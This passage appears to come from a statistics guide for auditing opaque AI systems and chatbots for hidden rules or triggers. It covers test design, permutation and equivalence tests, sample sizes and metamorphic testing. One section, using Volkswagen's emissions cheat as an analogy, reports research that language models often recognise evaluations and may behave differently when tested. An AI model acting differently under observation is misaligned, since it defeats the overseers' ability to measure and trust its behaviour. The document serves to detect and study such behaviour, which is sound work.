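The settings did give users some control. In one experiment, removing an interest in dating cut the number of ads with related keywords from 109 to 34, although the difference was only just significant after correction (p = 0.046). The results for weight loss were inconclusive. Altogether, the researchers ran 21 experiments with 17,370 simulated users and collected more than 600,000 ads.

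Datta and colleagues call the gender result discrimination, but they do not say who was responsible. Google may have let the advertiser target men, the advertiser may have got around Google's safeguards, or Google's software may have learned that men click on such ads more often. An outside observer cannot tell which of these happened. For the rehabilitation ads, the researchers suspect remarketing, in which a company advertises to people who have already visited its website, because Watershed's own site was among those the browsers visited. The ads would then have resulted from that visit and not from an inference about addiction, but the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

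### Systems that can recognize a test

Datta and colleagues also concede that Google might have noticed ten automated browsers at one address and treated them differently from ordinary users. A positive finding would still hold, since the browsers' gender setting would still have affected their ads, but real users might never see the effect. A negative finding would be less reliable, because a system that recognizes a test can behave well during it and differently the rest of the time.

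Volkswagen's diesel cars did this. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, drove three diesel cars on five routes in California with measuring equipment on board. One emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount. Both had been below the limit on the official test cycle in a laboratory. West Virginia University later confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) that these two cars were Volkswagens.

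Roads have hills and traffic, so a difference between road and laboratory emissions is not by itself evidence of a hidden rule. The third car, which mostly met the standard, exceeded it about tenfold on a hilly rural route. But the laboratory cycle includes a cold start, which usually increases these emissions, while the engines were already warm on the road. That difference should have made the road emissions lower.

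The explanation was software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emission controls on only then, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The agency puts the number of cars at about 590,000. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies, and a German court convicted four former executives of fraud in May 2025 (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*).

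Regulators had standardized and published the test conditions so that anyone could repeat the test fairly. Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that this also showed manufacturers exactly what a test looked like, and that software that recognizes a test is nearly impossible to discover during one. Because the test conditions triggered the software in every official laboratory run, repeating the official test, however often, would only have made the cars look clean.

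Language models can often recognize tests too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use to 12 models, and asked which were which. They measured the probability that a model would give a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best.

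Li and colleagues had trouble keeping other differences out of their comparison. The real conversations came from several AI models, and every judge tended to see those written by Claude models as more natural. In a separate experiment on conversations from real use, the identity of the model that wrote them accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Ideally, it would account for none. A judge's apparent skill at spotting tests could therefore depend partly on which models' conversations the researchers had collected.

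A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or act on it if it does. There is some evidence that models do notice. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of its runs on two groups of alignment tests, which check for behavior such as scheming or cheating, and in 0.018% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model talked about being tested so often.

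A model that recognizes it is being tested can distort a two-arm comparison in two ways. If both arms look like tests, the model may stop following a hidden rule in both, and the tester will find no difference. If only one arm looks like a test, for example because the tester wrote the requests about politician A herself and copied those about politician B from real users, she may find a difference unrelated to the politicians.

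The remedy for both problems is to make the requests resemble ordinary use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, often because of obvious features such as exam-style questions. It gave that label to 5.4% of real conversations, and the rate for simulated conversations that began with real users' messages was within a factor of 2.6 of that. Some tasks will always look like tests, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this does little harm if each kind of task is as common in the evaluation as in real use, since the same tasks would look just as much like tests there.

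An outsider can start from public collections of real chats. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, to forecast misbehavior rates. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. A tester who wants to compare two politicians can take real requests that mention one of them and send each request twice, once with each name.

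If she suspects that the system responds to being tested, she can vary whether it appears to be under test, as the road tests did for the cars. She would send the same tasks once as exam questions and once as a user might write them, and compare the quality of the answers. The two versions also have to differ in wording, so a small gap would prove little.

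## Choosing a statistical test and the number of runs

After collecting the answers, a tester has to decide whether the difference between her experimental conditions is larger than chance would produce. The right statistical test depends on what she measured and what she assigned at random. She should choose the test and the number of runs before sending the first request.

### A permutation test on ten sessions

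Suppose she opens ten fresh sessions and randomly assigns five to politician A and five to politician B. In each session she sends 20 requests, identical apart from the name, and counts the refusals. The A sessions give 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 refusals, an average of 10. The B sessions give 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, an average of 6, which is 4 lower.

If the name has no effect, chance alone decided which five counts ended up in arm A. There are 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 ways to choose five sessions out of ten, and her random draw made them equally likely. Her computer calculates the difference for each one. Only three give a difference of 4 or more. One puts 12, 11, 10 and both 9s in arm A, for a difference of 4.4. The other two put 12, 11, 10, 8 and one of the 9s there, for a difference of 4, and one of these is the actual assignment. The one-sided p-value is therefore 3/252, or 0.012. Including differences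 at least as large in the opposite direction doubles it to 0.024.

With five sessions per arm, the one-sided p-value reaches its minimum of 1/252, or about 0.004, only when every A session has more refusals than every B session. With three sessions per arm, there are only 20 possible assignments, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10. With 20 sessions per arm, there are about 138 billion assignments, too many to list, so the test uses a random sample of them. If c out of 9,999 random reshuffles give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + 9,999). The added 1 represents the actual assignment.

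This calculation relies only on the fact that she assigned the names at random. It remains valid if the counts don't follow a bell curve or if requests in the same session influence each other, so it suits an opaque system, where she could not check for either. The test loses some power because it compares only ten units. A test that treated her 200 requests as independent would give a p-value of about 0.005.

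A permutation test can compare the arms on any number calculated from the data, but a poor choice can hide a real effect. In each of 20 experiments, Tschantz and colleagues had five browsers visit car websites while five others sat idle, then collected ads from all ten. When they counted the car-related ads each browser received, the test was significant in 18 experiments. When they recorded only whether a browser had received any such ad, it was significant in none, because most browsers in both groups had received at least one. They recommend choosing the measure in a pilot study, because trying several on the real data would require correcting for the number of tests.

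### Shuffling whole tasks or accounts

When runs are correlated, the tester should shuffle labels across the units she assigned, not across individual runs. If she assigned each account to A or B, all of an account's runs must get the same label in each shuffle. If both arms use the same tasks, she can calculate the difference between A and B for each task. The test then swaps the labels for a whole task at a time, which reverses the sign of that task's difference.

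Otherwise she runs into the problem that the design effect measures, which can be severe. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) had language models play shoppers and say whether they would buy a product, wording each request in several ways. To see how often standard tests raise false alarms, they split 50 paraphrases of one request about sneakers into two halves and compared the halves. In the worst configurations, two common tests that treat each simulated shopper as independent gave false alarms in more than 80% of comparisons. A paraphrase that makes one simulated shopper more likely to buy tends to have the same effect on the others, so 50 shoppers who agree may all be responding to the same quirk of wording.

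Their solution is to average over the shoppers for each paraphrase and then flip the signs of whole paraphrases. This brought the false positive rate back to about 5%. They also found that, for the same number of calls, the test had more power for nearly every model with 20 paraphrases and five repeats each than with five paraphrases and 20 repeats each. Part of the reason is that five paraphrases allow only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06, and the test can hardly ever reach the 0.05 threshold. A tester who plans to flip signs needs at least six tasks or paraphrases, and preferably many more.

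### Yes-or-no results, scores and text

For yes-or-no results from independent runs, the usual choice is Fisher's exact test, a permutation test with a shortcut for the calculation. It holds the total number of refusals fixed and calculates how often a random split would divide them at least as unevenly. The chi-squared test approximates this and works well with large counts, but it can mislead with small ones. Suppose a chatbot refuses six of ten requests about A and one of ten about B. The basic chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.019, while Fisher's exact test gives 0.057. A common rule is to avoid chi-squared if the number of runs expected by chance is below five in any of the four categories (here, refusals and answers for A and for B). The expected number of refusals here is 3.5 for A and 3.5 for B, so the rule advises against chi-squared.

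Suppose she sends each of 100 tasks twice, once with each name. McNemar's test uses only the tasks where the chatbot refuses one version but not the other. Say it refuses only the A version of 15 tasks and only the B version of 5. If the name made no difference, the refused version of each of these 20 tasks would be equally likely to be A or B, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would be about 0.04.

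Scores and lengths often include a few extreme values. One 10,000-word answer among answers of about 300 words can dominate an average. A rank test, such as the Mann-Whitney test, sorts all the results from lowest to highest and compares where the two arms' results fall in that order, so the longest answer counts only as the longest. Ranking discards the size of the differences, which is a drawback if the suspected rule produces rare but very bad answers.

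Free-text answers have no natural order. The tester can grade each answer and compare the grades, but this finds only differences that her grading scheme covers. She can instead measure the distance between the two collections of texts. One such measure, Maximum Mean Discrepancy, has become common for checking a service against a trusted copy of its model. Rauba and colleagues built another, distribution-based perturbation analysis.

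### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

The method needs only repeated answers and an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

1. Collect k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the changed one.
2. Embed every answer. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge.
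3. Calculate the similarity of every pair of answers to the original prompt. These values form a distribution, P₀, which shows how much the answers vary when nothing changes. Then compare every original answer with every answer to the changed prompt to get a second distribution, P₁. With 20 answers per prompt, P₀ has 190 values and P₁ has 400.
4. Measure how far apart P₀ and P₁ are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, ω = ½KL(P₀‖M) + ½KL(P₁‖M), where M is the average of the two distributions and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P·log(P/M) over all values. It is zero if the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum if they do not overlap. This is the effect size.
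5. Pool the 2k answers, shuffle them into two new groups of k, and repeat steps 3 and 4. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an ω at least as large as the real one, with 1 added to both counts as before.

The test has to shuffle the answers rather than the similarities, because each answer contributes to many similarities, making them correlated. Reusing the same answers also saves money because shuffling requires no further calls to the model.

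In one case study, Rauba and colleagues asked models a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected only the non-medical roles to change the answers. The table gives ω for three of the nine models, with a dagger where the p-value was below 0.05. The last column comes from a separate check that used an embedding model called Jasper instead of their usual one.

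| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-3.5, Jasper embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.07† |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.03† |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.05† |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.09† |
| Comedian | 0.32† | 0.24 | 0.36† | 0.36† |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26† | 0.31† | 0.04† |
| Conference reviewer | 0.28† | 0.28† | 0.30† | 0.14† |
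| Child | 0.27 | 0.33† | 0.19 | 0.48† |

With the usual embedding, none of the medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, while five of the eight results for other roles were significant. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models do not show this pattern, although Llama-3.1-8B shows it at least as clearly as GPT-4. An ω of about 0.2 appears even in results that are not significant, so the effect size means little without its p-value.

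With the Jasper embedding, all eight roles had a significant effect on GPT-3.5, including the four medical ones. This may not be an error, because telling a model to act as a doctor may well change its answers slightly, and one embedding may detect a shift that another misses. The choice of distance measure matters too. In another check, the Jensen-Shannon divergence flagged two of the eight roles, while energy distance flagged all eight. A tester therefore has to choose both the embedding and the distance measure in advance, because otherwise she could get almost any result she wanted by changing them.

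Embeddings mainly capture what a text is about. Two programs that differ by one wrong character, or two medical answers that differ only in the dose, can have almost identical embeddings. If the suspected rule introduces subtle errors, running the code or checking the dose is a much better test.

Reducing responses to similarities can also hide an obvious change. Suppose a chatbot refuses the original request half the time and the changed one every time, and that refusals resemble each other as closely as answers do. Half the pairs of responses to the original request match, because both are refusals or both are answers. Half the pairs with one response from each prompt also match, because half the original responses are refusals. P₀ and P₁ are then practically the same, and the method misses the change. With 20 runs per prompt, counting refusals and applying Fisher's exact test would give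 a p-value of about 0.0004. Swapping the roles of the two prompts would also expose the change, since the responses to the changed prompt all match each other.

### How many runs to send

To plan a comparison of two refusal rates, the tester needs a guess at the normal rate, p₁, and the smallest change worth detecting, which gives the other rate, p₂. The number of independent runs per arm is

n = [z_α/2 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

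where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For a two-sided threshold of 5%, z_α/2 is 1.96, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.84. The *Two Proportions Sample Size Calculator*, a web tool for clinical trials, attributes the formula to a 1981 textbook by Joseph Fleiss.

Telling a 20% rate from a 30% rate with 80% power takes about 293 runs per arm. (*Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, gives 295.) Telling 20% from 40% takes only about 81, but telling 20% from 25% takes about 1,094, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs. The normal rate also matters, because results vary most when the rate is near one half. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 runs per arm, while telling 20% from 21% takes more than 25,000. Raising the power to 90% increases the number of runs needed to tell 20% from 30%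 to about 392 per arm.

If the runs are correlated, she has to either multiply these figures by the design effect or estimate the noise directly from same-input comparisons. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that the smallest difference a test will detect with 80% power is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), where the standard error is the standard deviation a measured gap would have across repeated experiments. For the chatbot that refuses 30% of the time, the standard error with 100 runs per arm was 6.5 points, so the test can reliably detect a gap of about 18 points.

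Kaplan used this rule to estimate the smallest change that 30 questions, each in six wordings, could detect in two small open-weight models. Where a model gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, the test could detect a change of roughly 3 points. Where models did so 63% to 85% of the time, the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 11 points, and detecting a 5-point change would have taken 50 to 140 questions. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so Kaplan recommends adding questions before paying for a better grader.

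### What a null result permits

Suppose the chatbot refuses 31 of 100 requests about A and 30 of 100 about B. The p-value is close to 1, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in refusal rates runs from about −12 to +14 percentage points. The data fit poorly with a rule that adds 20 points to the refusal rate for A, but they are compatible with one that adds 10.

People routinely treat a nonsignificant result as proof of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and in almost all of them the only basis was a nonsignificant result. An equivalence test can show that a difference is too small to matter, provided the tester defines "too small" in advance, though no test can show that a difference is exactly zero.

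To show that there is no meaningful difference, she sets a margin, say 5 points either way, and runs two one-sided tests. One tests against the hypothesis that the gap is −5 points or lower, and the other against the hypothesis that it is +5 or higher. If both are significant at 5%, she can report no meaningful difference. Equivalently, she can check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. In the example, the interval runs from about −10 to +12, so she can claim neither a difference nor equivalence.

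A statistically significant difference can still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether 12 models did equally well in both languages. Four models showed a statistically significant difference of at most 4.8 points, and all 12 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. In an audit for discrimination, a margin that wide could miss a hidden rule that adds several points to one group's refusal rate.

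The margin should therefore depend on the harm at stake. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, doctors treating lower back pain use 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter pain scale, the point at which patients say they feel slightly better. When there is no such standard, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably detect. This is practical, but it gives a tester with a small budget a wide margin and makes equivalence easier to claim, so a regulator should not accept this method from a company that audits itself.

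Showing equivalence takes slightly more runs than detecting a difference of the same size. For a refusal rate of 30% and a margin of 5 points, Lakens's formula gives about 1,440 runs per arm at 80% power, while telling 30% from 35% takes about 1,380. The equivalence figure assumes a true difference of zero, and any real difference raises it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a formula for paired tasks that produces lower run counts, but it accounts for the estimate falling outside the margin in only one direction. With no true difference, the estimate can fall outside in either direction, so Singh's run counts give about 60% power instead of the stated 80% and should be about 39% higher.

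Singh also audited 16 claims that a compressed model, a version shrunk to use fewer computing resources, was as good as the original. None had stated a margin in advance. In one of Singh's own experiments, two compressed versions of the same model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 math problems but disagreed on almost 18% of them, with about as many changes in each direction. A hidden rule's effects could cancel out in the same way, for example if it made a chatbot stricter about A on economic questions and more lenient on others. If the overall gap is small, it is worth checking whether the arms disagree on individual tasks more often than two sets of runs from the same arm do.

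Even a precise null result holds only for the conditions tested. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the share of acceptable answers to questions about the model's self-interest fell by 1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.2 to a rise of 1.4. With reasoning switched off, the share fell by 30 points. A tester who used only the default setting would have had good evidence of almost no change and missed the 30-point fall.

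### Stopping when the result looks good

The 5% false positive rate depends on the tester analyzing the data once, after a number of runs she fixed in advance. If she checks as she goes and stops at the first significant result, each check adds another chance of a false positive. According to *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, checking after every 10 observations, up to five times, can raise the rate to 14.3%.

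Checking more often makes a false positive more likely. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which people chose between imaginary political candidates at random, so no feature of a candidate had any effect. A conventional test, repeated after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, gave a false positive at some point in about 35% of the simulations. With no limit on the number of runs, a false positive would eventually be certain. A tester who watches refusals come in and saves the result when the gap looks convincing is doing much the same thing.

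She can avoid this by fixing the number of runs, or by using a sequential test, which sets a stricter standard so that she can check the results as often as she likes. In the same simulations, such a test kept the false positive rate below 5%. She can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends a Bayesian version of this for evaluating models, on the grounds that Bayesian conclusions do not depend on why data collection ended. However, this method does not guarantee a 5% false positive rate, and it assumes that the model stays the same throughout.

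### Why early effects shrink

Small first experiments exaggerate the effects they find. Suppose the true refusal rates are 30% for A and 20% for B, and many testers each send 50 runs per arm. At that size, the observed gap must be at least about 17 points to be significant, so only about one tester in five will get a significant result. Nearly all of those testers will overstate the true gap of 10 points, and on average they will report about 22. If only those testers publish, readers will think the effect is about twice as large as it is.

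Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A stricter threshold makes it worse, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* points out, because only larger gaps then pass. A significant result in a small study also does not prove that the effect is strong, because such results often reach significance partly by chance.

In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, Kaplan found a drop of about 18 points for self-interest, with an interval from roughly 7 to 30. Because he had chosen that behavior partly for its large effect, he wrote new questions and repeated the test. This time the drop was 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. The effect was real, but the first estimate was probably too high.

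A tester who finds an effect in a small pilot should estimate the effect's size from new runs only, and plan those runs for a smaller effect than the pilot showed. If the pilot shows refusal rates of 40% and 20%, the sample-size formula gives about 81 runs per arm. But if the true rates are 30% and 20%, a follow-up of that size will miss the difference about two-thirds of the time.

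## Separating a trigger from ordinary sensitivity to wording

Almost any change to the wording of a request shifts a language model's output distribution a little, so even a large, careful experiment showing that a chatbot refuses requests about politician A more often than requests about politician B does not prove that it has a rule about A. Suppose that replacing "write" with "compose" raises the refusal rate from 30% to 33%. A test with 100 runs per arm would usually miss this difference, but one with 5,000 per arm would detect it about 90% of the time, and one with enough runs almost certainly would. Because the hypothesis of no difference at all is nearly always false, rejecting it is weak evidence of a rule. A tester needs to know whether the suspected trigger changes the model's behavior more than neutral edits (changes that should not matter) do.

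### How much wording matters

Researchers call this tendency prompt sensitivity. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) notes that even small spelling errors can change a model's output, and finds that the template around a question affects the model's token scores more than the question itself does.

Repeating the same input cannot reveal prompt sensitivity, because the wording never changes. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), language models chose 20 genes from a fixed table of experimental results. Some models chose much the same genes each time they were given the same prompt, but hardly any of the same genes when given a similar prompt. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the change may have been a reasonable response to the instructions.

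The file format can matter too. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) uploaded the same content in four formats to four AI document services, and the decision depended on the format in about 41% of cases. In one example, GPT-4o read the records of two patients and was asked who needed care first. It correctly gave them equal priority when the records were in a plain text file, but put one ahead of the other because of their jobs when the records were in a CSV file, which stores data as a table. Someone who saw only the second answer might well suspect a hidden rule about employment. Decisions also varied across repeated runs, so some of the 41% is probably sampling noise.

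Poor grading can make a model seem more sensitive to wording than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if its phrasing is unexpected. The variation shrank when a language model did the grading. But these graders are also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the grading instructions in four ways and found that the resulting grades often disagreed. A tester should therefore choose one set of grading instructions in advance and use it for every arm of the test.

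### Metamorphic testing

Software testers have long worked with programs whose correct output nobody knows. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running such a program on two related inputs and checking a relation that should hold between the outputs. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Confirming that a route really is the shortest may be impractical, but the distance from x to y should equal the distance from y to x. If the program returns 34 one way and 30 the other, it has a bug, and the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. (Differential testing, by contrast, gives the same input to several systems.)

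Formally, a metamorphic relation has the form

R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where f is the program, R_i is the relation between the inputs and R_o is the relation that should then hold between the outputs. It need not be an equality. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a search engine, which should never return more results after the user adds a keyword. Google passed this test with about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing".

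A relation can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that swapping the start and end points works only if every connection runs both ways. In a city with one-way streets, a tester who used this relation would report bugs in a perfectly good program. Relations for AI systems are even easier to get wrong:

- A customer's home town should not change the security of the code that a model writes for her. A tester who demands identical code will raise false alarms, because address formats and languages differ from place to place. Even the security features may properly differ if the towns are in countries with different laws on encryption or personal data. Choosing two towns in the same country avoids this problem, but would miss a rule about countries.
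- A patient's gender should not change how urgently a model tells her to see a doctor. This is reasonable for a sprained ankle. It is wrong for abdominal pain if one version of the patient could be pregnant.
- A large rise in a patient's cholesterol should change the recommended treatment. Rauba and colleagues used edits of this kind, which ought to matter, alongside edits that ought not to, such as changing the patient's name. The relation fails if the patient's risk was already high enough for treatment, since the recommendation should then stay the same.

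### False alarms in half a million tests

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier papers, each a rule for how a model's output should respond to a change in its input. They tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The models answered questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence followed from another, rated how positive a text was and identified how two people or things were related. A typical test introduced a spelling mistake or a synonym and checked whether the answer stayed the same. The models violated the relation in 18% of about 560,000 tests, and the rate for individual relations ranged from almost zero to 80%.

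The researchers then inspected more than 900 violations by hand and judged 38% of them to be false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, gives a false alarm rate of 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was the edit itself. One automatic misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may properly raise its score for positive sentiment. In other cases, the software compared the answers incorrectly. Asked how Charles II was related to Charles I, a model could correctly say either "son" or "successor", but the software treated these as a contradiction.

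Repeating the tests reduces sampling noise but does not remove such errors, because a wrongly specified relation can produce the same false alarm each time. When Cho and colleagues ran every violation nine more times, 28% recurred in all ten runs. Among the violations they had inspected, 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad edit recurred in every run, compared with 21% of the real faults. Even a real fault need not come from a hidden rule, as there is no reason to think anyone designed these models to treat misspelled questions differently.

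### Comparing distributions instead of single outputs

Ordinary metamorphic testing compares one output with another, so a chatbot that refuses 30% of requests at random would violate even the relation "same request, same decision" 42% of the time. In 2007 Guderlei and Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing for programs with random outputs. As Segura and colleagues describe it, the tester runs the program many times on the original input and many times on the changed one, then uses a hypothesis test to compare the two sets of outputs. Guderlei and Mayer demonstrated it on only one program and one relation, but other researchers later used it to find faults in a health care simulation.

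For the chatbot, the relation becomes "the name does not change the refusal rate", and the tests for comparing two arms apply directly. But the relation still requires the two rates to be exactly equal, so with enough runs, even replacing "write" with "compose" would violate it.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary sensitivity to wording can look like gender bias. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed its answer to 14.1% when they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence without changing its meaning.

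Yang and colleagues also reanalyzed MedPerturb, an earlier study that had found models more sensitive than human experts to a patient's gender and style of writing. It used 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. Four edits swapped the gender, removed it, added expressions of uncertainty or made the language more colorful. They matched each edit with a neutral rewording that changed a similar share of the tokens, and tried both on two Llama models. The edit had a significantly larger effect than the rewording in only five of 120 tests, all for colorful language in the smaller model. Those five results are slightly less certain because the colorful versions often changed more than half the tokens, and the rewordings could not always change as many.

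Comparing the edits only with sampling noise would have made the models look much more sensitive to them. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers significantly more than rerunning the same prompt did. In 12 of those 14, the edit's effect was not significantly larger than that of a neutral rewording.

To check that an effect could meet this strict standard, Yang and colleagues asked "Is this patient male?" and swapped the patient's gender. The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. The method also detected a much subtler effect in two Qwen models that had to say whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the odds of "professor" by roughly 40%, but this hardly ever changed the final answer because the models were usually very confident.

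The last result shows why the direction of a shift matters as well as its size. Suppose a neutral edit raises the refusal rate by 10 points on half of 100 tasks and lowers it by 10 points on the other half, while a trigger raises it by 10 points on all of them. The average size of the change is 10 points in both cases, but the average signed change is zero for the neutral edit and 10 points for the trigger. A tester who suspects a bias in one direction should therefore average the signed changes over many tasks.

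Yang and colleagues could read the probabilities that their models gave to each answer. Outsiders often can't, so they have to estimate them by running each prompt many times. A null result doesn't rule out a trigger, because some of the supposedly neutral rewordings may have changed the meaning. That would make the neutral shifts too large and hide a real effect.

### The ranking test

An outside tester can make the same comparison using only counts. Suppose a chatbot refuses 30% of requests for a poem about "a well-known politician", and the tester suspects that it refuses more often when the request names politician A.

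1. She chooses 20 other politicians, whose names will serve as neutral edits, before seeing any results.
2. She writes 21 versions of the request, one for each name, and sends each version the same number of times in shuffled order.
3. For each name, she subtracts 30 points from the refusal rate to get its shift.
4. She ranks the 21 shifts from highest to lowest.

If A's name is no different from the 20 neutral edits, it is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking. The chance that it ranks first is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. In general, if A's name ranks r-th against m neutral edits, the p-value is r/(m + 1).

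Suppose the other names produce shifts between −6 and +9 points. A shift of +20 for A would rank first, but a shift of +8 would rank second at best, giving a p-value of at least 2/21, or 0.095. Yet with 1,000 runs per version, directly comparing A's 38% with the original 30% gives a p-value of about 0.0002. The chatbot does refuse the request more often when it names A, but an ordinary name can produce a shift at least as large.

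Economists use the same reasoning when only one state has passed a law. California raised its cigarette tax in 1988, and a well-known study estimated the effect on smoking by comparing the state with a weighted average of other states. A placebo test repeats the calculation for each of 38 other states, as if it had raised the tax. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) reports a p-value of 0.026 for California, which is 1/39, the lowest possible with 39 states.

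With 20 neutral edits, the p-value can't fall below 0.048, no matter how extreme A's shift is or how many runs the tester sends. To reach 0.01 she needs 99 neutral edits, and to reach 0.001 she needs 999. She may need these lower p-values even for a modest claim. For example, if she tests five suspected triggers and divides the 0.05 threshold by five to account for the multiple tests, she can't get a significant result for any of them with 20 neutral edits.

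The number of runs still affects her chance of finding a real trigger. If A's name adds 10 percentage points to a refusal rate of 30% and the other names have no effect, A will come first only about 60% of the time with 100 runs per version, and about 98% of the time with 400. Real neutral edits have some effect, so she would need a larger difference or more tasks to have the same chance of finding the trigger.

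### Choosing neutral edits that match the trigger

The ranking is fair only if the trigger would be equally likely to have any rank when the suspected rule does not exist. *Identification and Inference for Synthetic Controls with Confounding* (2023) makes a similar point about placebo tests in economics, which rely on symmetry between the units being compared. For a chatbot, the neutral edits should resemble the trigger in everything except the suspected feature.

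Length is the easiest property to match between a suspected trigger and the neutral edits it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens changed by a neutral rewording from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one triage question rose from 6% to 14%. A suspected trigger that adds a paragraph will therefore tend to change more answers than neutral edits that replace a word, even if the paragraph's content is irrelevant.

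The comparison names should share A's topic because a model may be cautious about a whole subject. If the tester compared politician A with 20 chefs, A could draw the most refusals merely because the chatbot avoids politics. But names that are too similar to A can hide a trigger. If a hidden rule covers A's whole party and half of the 20 comparison politicians belong to it, they will draw extra refusals too, and A will not stand out.

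The neutral edit should also be as strange as the edit being tested. A coding request that mentions the customer's religion is odd, and a model may react to the oddness rather than the religion. The customer's blood type would therefore be a better neutral edit than a Friday deadline. The same applies to statements about the user. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) measured how answers shifted with phrases such as "I am a Democrat" and with directives such as "Explain your reasoning". In a test of political bias, "I am a gardener" would be a much better neutral edit than the directive, which changes the kind of answer requested.

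The tester should check that the edits are neutral before looking at the refusal rates, or she will be tempted to discard whichever neutral edit outranks the trigger. For *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), researchers ran 26 models 30 times on each original statistics question and 30 times on an edited version. The differences in the number of correct answers centered near zero, so the edits did not help or hurt overall, though individual edits could still have done either. Human readers can catch some of these, although they may not fully agree that two texts are equivalent. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a similarity program gave the reworded prompts an average of 0.93 out of 1, while three human annotators gave them 76 out of 100.

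### Paraphrases, doses and unrelated tasks

A trigger may rank first only because of how it happened to be worded. Yang and colleagues note that a prompt can convey a single fact in many ways, each with its own words and grammar. The tester can refer to A by name, by office or by a famous speech. If all of these raise the refusal rate, the chatbot is probably responding to who A is.

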